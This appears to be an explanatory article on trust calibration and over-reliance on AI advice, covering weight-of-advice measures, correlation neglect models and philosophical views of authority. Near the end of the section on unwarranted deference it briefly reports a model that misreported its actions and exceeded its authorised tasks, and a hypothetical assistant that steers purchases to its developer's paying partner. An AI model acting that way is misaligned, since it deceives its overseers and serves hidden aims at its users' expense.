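# Deference to the AI System Believed Most Accurate: Trust Calibration and Over-Reliance

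## Trust, reliance and decision authority

Deference to an AI system means adopting its answer in place of one's own judgment. People defer most readily to the source they believe is most accurate, and for many decisions that source is now software. The software proposes a diagnosis, a route, or a decision on a loan application, and a person approves the proposal. Deferring can be the right thing to do, because some systems make fewer mistakes than the people who use them. But every system makes some mistakes, and a person who no longer forms a judgment has no basis for noticing them. Engineers and psychologists were studying this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before current AI systems existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

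*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions researchers still use, cites the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Each pilot was an operator, the person responsible for a decision made with an automated system's help. The pilots kept formal authority, the recognised right to make that decision, until the end. But effective authority, which belongs to the person or system whose judgment actually settles the decision, had passed to the autopilot.

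In office work, too, the person who formally makes a decision may not be the one who effectively makes it. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that when a tool puts forward one output for the user to accept or reject, the AI "effectively makes the choice". That is too strong as a general rule, because an operator who checks each proposal against the evidence and rejects the bad ones still makes the decision, even if bad ones are rare. A better test is to change the recommendation while keeping the case the same. If the decision changes whenever the recommendation does, the system has effective authority, no matter who signs the form. An experimenter can run this test, but someone who has only the signed forms cannot tell careful approval from automatic approval.

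People sometimes give up effective authority knowingly. Benk and Sokol treat following a recommendation as a form of delegation, one of several strategies that people choose for making decisions, often before any particular decision comes up. A manager who decides on Monday to accept the software's stock orders all week has made a real decision. Problems arise when nobody has chosen to delegate, or when somebody has but never reviews that choice.

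Researchers study this shift under several names and in separate literatures. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, write about complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works, and about automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct. Computer scientists who run experiments with AI recommendations mostly write about over-reliance. Psychologists of judgment study advice-taking, a tradition that began with human advisors. Baines, Dalal and colleagues observed in 2024 that there was not yet an interdisciplinary review comparing advice from AI with advice from people. The boundaries are unclear even within one tradition. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) report that researchers disagree on whether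 complacency and automation bias are separate phenomena, and use the two terms interchangeably. Studies that may count as evidence of deference also measure different things, such as missed alarms in a simulator or shifted estimates in a psychology laboratory.

### Attitude and behaviour

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will serve a person's goals when the person depends on it, the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Other writers define trust differently. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an expectation.

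Lee and See define trust as an attitude rather than a behaviour so that they can distinguish trusting a system from using it. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Another may distrust a system but use it anyway because there is no alternative.

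*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' own ratings of how much they relied on an AI system with how often they took its recommendation. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Lee and See discuss a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. One experiment cannot establish that, but it is a good reason not to infer over-reliance from a trust questionnaire.

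Deference is narrower than reliance. A radiologist who acts on software's marking of a scan has relied on the software, even if they first read the scan themselves and compared their reading with the marking. They have deferred to the software only if they acted on the marking instead of reading the scan.

### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Lee and See plot trust on the vertical axis against the system's capability on the horizontal axis. Trust equals capability on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, and points below it represent distrust, where trust falls short.

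They add two properties that a single average would hide. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function of the system (functional specificity) or to its state at a particular moment (temporal specificity). Suppose a program reads typed forms correctly 98% of the time and handwritten ones 70% of the time, and receives equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 84%. A clerk who expects 84% accuracy on every form has perfectly calibrated trust on average, but trusts the program too much on handwritten forms and double-checks typed ones with little benefit.

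Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the system does and how well it has done it), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Perceived accuracy, the operator's belief about how often a source is right, belongs under performance and may differ from the source's actual accuracy. They also report that trust resting on a single ground tends to be fragile, so an operator who knows only that a system has a good record may trust it much less after a visible failure.

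Lee and See describe mismatches between trust and capability using two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can take the form of a failure to monitor the system or a biased decision. Disuse is neglect of a system that could have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley also defined abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard to what is left for the human to do. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so designers or managers may be at fault for an operator's error.

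Their account of disuse centres on false alarms. For example, an alarm might catch 99% of real faults and go off wrongly in 5% of fault-free hours, on a machine that develops a fault in one hour out of a thousand. Over 100,000 hours, it would give 99 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in fifty would be real. An operator who learns from this experience to ignore the alarm will sooner or later ignore a real fault. The designers caused this behaviour by setting the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is.

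Current experiments mostly use terms that apply to single decisions. Over-reliance is following a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. These terms overlap with misuse and disuse but do not match them exactly, since an operator can misuse a system that has given no advice. Another pair of terms reflects this possibility. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion without checking it against other information, as when a writer changes a correct word because a spell-checker marked it as misspelt. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no flag, as when the writer leaves in a misspelling that the spell-checker missed.

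To observe omissions, an experimenter has to plant a fault that the system does not flag. Studying whether people follow bad recommendations takes a different design. The two kinds of error overlap when software labels every case. If a program labels a scan "normal" and the doctor therefore misses a tumour, the doctor has both followed a wrong suggestion and overlooked something the system did not flag.

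### First answer, advice, final answer

Psychologists of advice-taking usually work with what they call the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, gives an answer, say the distance between two cities. The experimenter then shows the judge someone else's answer, or an algorithm's, and the judge may revise. Because the first answer is on record, the experimenter can calculate how far the advice moved the judge. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

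weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A judge who starts at 200 km, sees advice of 300 km and settles on 240 km gives the advice a weight of 40/100, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it completely, which is deference in the strict sense.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Judges in this literature typically move about 30% of the way from their own answer toward the advisor's, and Bailey and colleagues take 50% as the rational figure. Moving halfway makes sense when the two answers are about equally good and independent of each other. Treating answers as independent when they share evidence or errors is a mistake called correlation neglect. Judges should move more than 50% of the way when the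 advisor is much better than they are.

Bailey and colleagues found that judges were influenced most by what they were told about the advisor. Judges moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for high quality. Because descriptions can be false, perceived accuracy can lead people towards a bad source or away from a good one. Researchers disagree about whether describing the advisor as an "algorithm" makes people give its advice more weight (algorithm appreciation) or less (algorithm aversion).

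Average weight of advice does not show how many people handed the decision over to the adviser. An average of 0.4 may come from a hundred people who each moved 40% of the way toward the advice, or from forty who adopted it fully and sixty who ignored it. Only the second group includes anyone who deferred. The measure also does not show whether people were right to give the advice that weight.

### Agreement and over-reliance

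For decisions that are choices between options, the agreement rate (how often the operator's final answer matches the system's) is easy to collect, but it cannot measure over-reliance because an operator can agree with the system without being influenced by it. Consider a person who answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and never sees the advice of a system that is correct 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the two will agree on 74% of questions (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong). Counting only the cases where the system is wrong does not solve the problem, because the same person would still match a fifth of its wrong answers by making the same mistakes independently.

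Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this case in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, after reviewing 22 experiments. The switch rate, how often people change their answer after seeing the advice, fails for a related reason, since a switch may be a correction or a new mistake. Experimenters need the first answer, the advice and the final answer, each marked right or wrong against the ground truth (the known correct answer). Raees and Papangelis set out the eight possible combinations. An older scoring method ignores the first answer. A newer one, from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, counts only the cases where exactly one of the first answer and the advice is right.

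| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Older scoring | Effect on the newer ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | none |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | none |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | lowers relative AI reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | raises relative AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | lowers relative self-reliance |
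| right | wrong | right | appropriate | raises relative self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | none |
| right | right | right | appropriate | none |

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of final answers that were right among cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the same share among cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

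Suppose a person judges 100 yes-or-no cases, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 30 cases the first answer is wrong and the AI is right, and the person switches in 24 of them, so relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.8. In 10 cases the first answer is right and the AI is wrong, and the person keeps the first answer in 3 of them, so relative self-reliance is 3/10, or 0.3. In the other 60 cases the first answer already matches the advice, and the person keeps it. The final answers agree with the AI's in 91% of cases, but a careful operator with an excellent system could have the same agreement rate.

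This person gave way in 80% of disagreements when the system was right and in 70% when it was wrong, so whether the advice was correct made little difference to whether they took it. Even so, the advice raised their score on the 40 disputed cases from 10 right answers to 27, and following the system every time would have given 30. A low relative self-reliance therefore does not by itself prove that a person should have deferred less.

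Experimenters report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance because a change in the interface can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly separates correct from incorrect advice. Adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But participants overrode wrong advice at about the same rate without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. These separate results do not show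 the improvement in judgment that the overall score alone would suggest.

Both ratios are hard to measure. They require a first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed got one by making people commit themselves before they saw the advice. Few workplaces do that, and the extra step may itself keep people thinking. An accurate system also gives few wrong recommendations, so relative self-reliance has to be calculated from a handful of cases. A result of 3 out of 10, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.65. Both ratios also require a known right answer. Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker in fog who asks an AI tool for a path. The tool recommends the shorter path and is right about the distance, but the hiker takes it and is hurt in a storm because it has no shelter. Whether the hiker relied on the tool too much depends on whether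 the right answer was the shorter path or the safer one, and for many of the decisions that people now bring to AI systems, nobody has settled such criteria in advance.

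## When following the more accurate source is correct

Some decisions have a right answer that somebody can check. For these, if one source is right more often than another and nothing distinguishes the case at hand from the rest, following the more accurate source produces more right answers. Psychologists have been asking since the 1950s whether people or formulas are more accurate.

### The evidence in favour of deference

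Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of turning data about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, a professional considers the case informally and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. Both can start from the same interview ratings and test results, so comparing them shows which method combines the data better.

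*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared mechanical methods, such as formulas, with professionals' judgment. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the professionals were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Even when the two are equally accurate, there is some reason to use the formula, because it costs less and always gives the same answer to the same data. However, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely superior to doctors' judgment.

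These studies compare a person with a formula, but an operator who works with an AI system sees its answer and then makes up their own mind. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI's help. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

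That second average combines two opposite results. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so in the experiments where the AI was better, people would usually have scored higher by accepting its answer every time.

Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. People with the AI did worse than the AI alone because they overruled it when it was right. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest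 that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it directly.

The participants may also have had little chance to learn when to defer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 papers had a condition in which participants learned the right answers. With this feedback, human–AI combinations scored 0.12 above the better of the human or the AI alone, and without it they scored 0.17 below, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, combinations scored 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without. None of the studies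 varied feedback experimentally, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

An update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reports much the same pattern as the original from an almost entirely new set of experiments. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments never measured the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and humans audited a sample of just 30 papers at each stage. There were earlier signs that the shortfall might be disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

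Many studies report a benefit from AI assistance without showing whether the operator improved on the AI's own answers. Most of the 140 studies in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits from human-AI teams, but researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently. A hospital deciding whether its doctors should defer to the software needs a comparison between doctors using it and the software alone.

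### Agreement, disagreement and shared errors

A simple model shows why a less accurate person finds it hard to improve on a more accurate AI. Suppose a person answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI system answers 90% correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is just as likely to be wrong on questions the AI gets right as on those it gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on 34 on average, and the AI is right on 27 of those, or 79%. They agree on the other 66, and their shared answer is right on 63, or 95%.

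A person who always follows the AI gets 90 right. If they overrule it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, they correct 3.5 of its errors on average but introduce 13.5 of their own, and their score falls to 80. Overruling raises their score only if they are right in more than half of the cases where they do it. In this model they are right in only about a fifth of all disagreements, so they would need some way to identify the ones where they are likely to be right.

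The person's own judgment is still useful for finding the AI's errors. The 34 disagreements contain 7 of the AI's 10 errors, so a senior colleague who reviews only those cases can catch most of the errors by checking a third of the cases. But this depends on the person's errors being independent of the AI's, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgments may be wrong in the same cases because both draw on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. A doctor and a diagnostic program that both learned from the same outdated textbook will make some of the same mistakes.

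Now suppose the person is also wrong on 80% of the questions that the AI gets wrong, while both keep the same overall accuracy.

| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 68 |
| Only the AI right | 27 | 22 |
| Only the person right | 7 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 8 |
| Shared answer right, when they agree | 95.5% | 89.5% |
| AI right, when they disagree | 79.4% | 91.7% |

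Agreement no longer makes an answer more likely to be right. Shared answers are correct 89.5% of the time, slightly less often than the AI's answers overall. Reviewing the disagreements also becomes much less useful, because they contain only 2 of the AI's 10 errors.

A doctor who doesn't know about the overlap will still do best by following the AI, so the mistake affects only their confidence. They believe that an agreed answer has a 4.5% chance of being wrong, when the true figure is 10.5%. If a clinic's rule is to skip further tests only when the doctor is at least 95% sure, this doctor will skip tests that the rule requires.

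### What correlation neglect costs

Correlation neglect can also make the answers themselves worse when people combine evidence by degree, as they do in estimating a quantity. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens. They imagine a large pool of equally informative clues about the quantity. The person has some of these clues, and the AI uses some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

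In this model, the person knows exactly how good each source is and makes only one mistake, treating the two as independent. Any harm therefore comes from counting their shared clues twice, not from misjudging their accuracy. The net benefit of the AI's advice is the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it, so the advice makes the person worse off when the penalty exceeds that value.

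Amin and colleagues measure the quality of a source by its precision, the inverse of the variance of its errors. Write p for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h for the person's own information and a for the AI's, and let T = p + h + a. The expected squared error of someone who ignores the overlap is then

1/T + 2λa/T²

The first term is the error that this person would make if the sources really were independent, and the second is the cost of the overlap. With p = h = 1 and an overlap of two-thirds, the model gives these expected squared errors:

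| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring the overlap | Person with AI, allowing for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

In the top row, new information from the weak AI could reduce the person's error by about 0.009, but double-counting adds about 0.020, so the person would do better without the AI. In the middle row, the person using the AI is more accurate than either alone. In the bottom row, the AI's help still improves the person's estimate, but adopting the AI's estimate outright would be better. At this overlap, the advice starts to help when the AI's precision passes 0.67, and the AI alone becomes more accurate than the assisted person at about 1.11.

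The size of the overlap determines which of these outcomes are possible. Below one-half, advice helps this person however weak the AI is. Between one-half and an upper limit (three-quarters when p = h), an improving AI first harms the person's performance, then helps it, and finally does better alone than the assisted person. Above that limit, the assisted person is never the best option, whatever the AI's quality. Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone will eventually outperform the assisted person at any positive overlap, as long as people don't get better at using its advice. Someone who allowed for the overlap would never do worse than either source, as the last column of the table shows.

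They also argue that the overlap should stay roughly constant as AI systems improve. If a better system draws more clues at random from the same pool, it picks up new and redundant ones in the same proportions. This stops being true when a system gains access to a new kind of data, such as sensor readings or scans, or when operators themselves change what they look at.

A medical example shows how much an independent second source can add. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If half of the AI's false alarms fall on patients the doctor has also wrongly flagged, two flags raise the probability to only about 9%. A doctor who assumed independence and treated everyone flagged twice would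 then treat about ten healthy patients for every one with the disease.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers, extends the analysis to yes-or-no decisions and adds trust. It describes a worker who expresses evidence as log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. The worker multiplies the AI's log-odds by a trust weight β and adds the result to their own. A β of 1 means that the worker takes the AI's evidence at face value, and a β of 0.5 means that they count it at half strength. If the worker ignores the overlap altogether, a weak enough AI will harm them whenever the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. At full trust that limit is one-half, as in the estimation model.

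As a result, a better AI can make a person less accurate. Suppose a worker is right 76.0% of the time alone and uses an AI with an overlap of 0.9. According to the formula in Kong and colleagues' paper, an AI that is right 59% of the time lowers the fully trusting worker's accuracy to 75.4%, and one that is right 65% of the time lowers it to 75.1%. The stronger AI gives its answers with more confidence, but most of that confidence comes from clues the worker has already counted. The new clues start to outweigh the double-counting only when the AI is right about 74% of the time.

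Undertrust can reduce the errors caused by this mistaken belief about the overlap, though it doesn't correct the belief. With the same 65% AI, a worker who counts its evidence at half strength is right 75.8% of the time, while one who counts it at one and a half times its strength is right 74.2% of the time. But undertrust is a disadvantage when the AI is strong. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone becomes more accurate than the half-trusting worker once it is right about 80% of the time, but it must be right about 82% of the time to beat the fully trusting worker. The best level of trust therefore depends on the AI's strength and the overlap, and teaching all workers to count the AI's evidence at full strength could make some of them less accurate.

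These losses are small, and in the yes-or-no model they occur only when the AI is less accurate than the worker. If the AI is more accurate, even a worker who ignores the overlap does at least as well as they would alone, though they may still do worse than the AI. But in the estimation model, a very high overlap can make even a more accurate AI harmful to the person it assists.

Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers answered first, saw a response from one of two language models, and answered again. In the analysed sample, their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with the stronger model, GPT-4o, reached 85.1%, compared with 88.4% for the model alone. Workers with the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8b, reached 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for the model alone,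 a difference too small to show which was more accurate.

The workers' main mistake was giving the AI's evidence too little weight, only about 28% of what an ideal reasoner would have given it. Kong and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that workers ignored the overlap completely, but could not estimate how much workers allowed for it. The estimated overlaps were only 0.07 and 0.13, well below the levels at which the model predicts harm, so ChatBench provides little evidence about that prediction. Some evidence for it comes from radiologists, who have treated AI probabilities as independent of their own reading.

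Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, to see what better trust would have achieved. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, it did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because workers could read the AI's reasoning and spot flaws in it. But the rule used how often each AI model got that particular question right in up to 50 attempts, which the workers didn't know. Part of what looks like undertrust may be that workers couldn't tell when the AI was reliable.

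### When deference is unwarranted

A system that is more accurate on average can still be the wrong source to follow in a particular case. One reason is that it may be less accurate than the alternative on some kinds of cases. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of common cases and 45% of rare ones, and one case in ten is rare, so its overall accuracy is 90%. A person who is right 70% of the time on both kinds is much less accurate overall, but sending the rare cases to that person raises the combined accuracy to 92.5%.

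Somebody or something has to recognise the rare cases, but not perfectly. Sending a rare case to the person raises the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points, and sending a common case lowers it by the same amount. The arrangement therefore improves accuracy as long as more than half of the cases sent to the person are rare. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of the work also did better than those in which they didn't, although other differences between the experiments may explain this.

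Accuracy also gives every error equal weight, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that over 1,000 cases a screening system misses 30 diseases and raises 10 false alarms, while a doctor misses 5 and raises 95. The system is right 96% of the time and the doctor 90%. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the system's errors add up to 610 units of harm and the doctor's to 195. The doctor is the better choice whenever a miss is more than 3.4 times as harmful as a false alarm.

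Doctors and formulas may require different amounts of evidence before calling a case positive, which may explain some of the disagreement over which is better. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* attributes the differences between them mostly to this threshold, and concludes that the better method depends on the harms of each kind of error. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may belong in the process despite a lower average accuracy if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, as in radiology or bail decisions. But the system may still be the better choice when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If a hospital can make the system flag cases on weaker evidence, it may miss fewer cases than the doctor and also raise fewer false alarms.

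An operator may also know something about the case that the system doesn't. In the standard example, given by the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. In the yes-or-no model with independent errors, an operator should use such knowledge to overrule a 90% accurate AI only when it makes them more than 90% sure. Suppose a technician recognises a familiar fault in a fifth of cases and is right 95% of the time when they do. Overruling the AI only in those cases raises overall accuracy from 90% to 91%, even if the technician is right just 70% of the time across all cases.

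However, the technician has to be right about when to be confident. If they feel equally sure in those cases but are right only 80% of the time, overruling the AI lowers overall accuracy to 88%. The information must also be new. A nurse who saw a patient spit out a tablet has evidence that the hospital's records lack, but rereading the chart mostly counts the same evidence again. An operator who no longer examines cases, as can happen after long use of a reliable system, will have no such new evidence.

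Some decisions depend on values as well as predictions, and a system's record of accurate predictions justifies deferring to it only on the predictions. Suppose a system correctly estimates that an operation has a 5% chance of killing a patient and an 80% chance of restoring their ability to walk. Whether the operation is worth the risk depends on how much the patient wants to walk and how much they fear dying. The surgeon should defer to the system about the two probabilities if it estimates them better, but that is no reason to let it decide whether to operate. Similarly, a judge who is given a 30% risk of reoffending still has to decide whether that is too high for release. A system can also predict what the patient would choose, but the only way to check that prediction is to compare it with the patient's own decision.

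Finally, the system may serve aims that conflict with the operator's. Its errors are then unlikely to be random, and counting them will understate the harm. Imagine a purchasing assistant that finds the best price on 980 orders out of 1,000 and steers the other 20 to a company that pays its developer, at an extra cost of £5,000 each. A human buyer who overpays by £200 on 100 orders makes five times as many errors, but costs the employer £20,000 compared with the assistant's £100,000. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to exceed its authorised tasks (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had nonetheless become more capable at complex work, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after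 safety tests*.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Even when deference is warranted, it's unclear what operators should do with their own view of the case. They could set it aside entirely, or keep it and treat the system's answer as one more piece of evidence. Philosophers have debated the same choice for human authorities.

Joseph Raz defended the first option for legal and political authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his account, an authority is normally legitimate for a person if that person would comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following the authority's directives than by working the reasons out alone. The directive then pre-empts those reasons, meaning that it replaces them instead of being weighed alongside them. Raz argues that someone who follows a better judge only when they agree with it gains nothing. The person in the 70/90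 model who overruled half of the AI's disagreements had the same problem and scored 80 instead of 90.

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended this view to belief. She argues that if a person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out themselves, the authority's belief gives them a reason that replaces their other reasons on the question. The person still exercises judgment, mainly in deciding whom to believe.

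Jennifer Lackey objects, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), that people who let an authority's word replace their own reasons are defenceless when the authority goes badly wrong. For example, followers may have good grounds to trust a religious leader who one day tells them something monstrous. Their own moral convictions ought to count against what he says, but they can't if his word has replaced their reasons. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence that the listener weighs along with everything else, as a jury does with an expert witness.

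Raz partially answers this kind of objection by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. A long sum can be off by thousands without anyone noticing until they redo it. But if exactly one of the figures is not a whole number, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, even if only by a fraction. An authority's directives might bind people except when the mistake is clear. Under this rule, an operator would reject a recommended dose for a patient who has already died, but would not try to recalculate every plausible dose. The rule would not help with errors that look plausible, which are the ones operators most need to catch.

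In principle, the models support Lackey's view. Someone who weighs all the evidence correctly never does worse on average than someone who discards part of it, and can better judge how likely each answer is to be right. In the 70/90 model with independent errors, a person who replaces their own view with the AI's should be 90% confident in every answer. A person who weighs both views gives the same answers, but knows that they are right 95.5% of the time when the two views agree and 79% of the time when they differ.

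But the experiments give some support to Raz and Zagzebski, because real people weigh evidence badly. The participants who judged hotel reviews and the ChatBench workers who used GPT-4o would both have scored higher if they had always adopted the AI's answer. For an operator with no special knowledge of a case, always following a well-tested system can be better than judging case by case, provided that the case resembles those the system was tested on and none of the exceptions above applies.

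In practice, an operator can also combine the two positions by recording their own answer, acting on the system's, and sending the disagreements to someone else for review. The system's answer then replaces theirs as the basis for action, but their judgment still helps to find its errors. How much it helps depends on how far the operator's errors overlap with the system's. In the example above, the disagreements contained seven of the AI's ten errors when the two judgments were independent and two when they weren't. The arrangement also takes time, since the operator must still judge every case even though their own answer will almost never decide it.

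## How reliance grows over repeated use

An operator whose judgment almost never changes the outcome has little reason to keep judging carefully. Over weeks or months, this can start a feedback loop. The system gives good answers, so the operator comes to think it more accurate and checks it less. The operator then finds fewer errors, takes this as a sign of still greater accuracy, and checks even less. Effective authority can pass to the system this way even though no one decided to delegate it and the system hasn't improved.

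The loop depends on what people conclude from answers they didn't check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population of users who face a series of tasks. They can solve each one alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the answer and verify it. Users learn how good the AI is only by verifying its answers. Accepting an answer unchecked leaves them with a vaguer impression that tends to be optimistic. The simulation can show what follows if people learn this way, but experiments are needed to test whether they do.

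Writing mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that operators stop monitoring an automatic controller effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also doubted that operators could check the system effectively even when they tried, and called the task impossible. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors and decides faster, the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgment was inadequate, that judgment is a poor test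 of the result.

Bainbridge also worried that operators would lose their skills, because knowledge of how a plant behaves develops through use and fades without it. Evidence of skill loss among endoscopists has since revived this worry. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. She didn't think reliance was inevitable, though. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

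Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks shifts attention away from the automated one. If nothing goes noticeably wrong, the neglect has saved effort, so it becomes a habit, which psychologists call learned carelessness. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to medicine and argue that expertise does not protect clinicians from it.

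Learned carelessness doesn't require a false belief about the system's accuracy. Telling operators the true error rate would correct such a belief, but it might not help those who already know the rate and have got out of the habit of checking.

### How little a clean record proves

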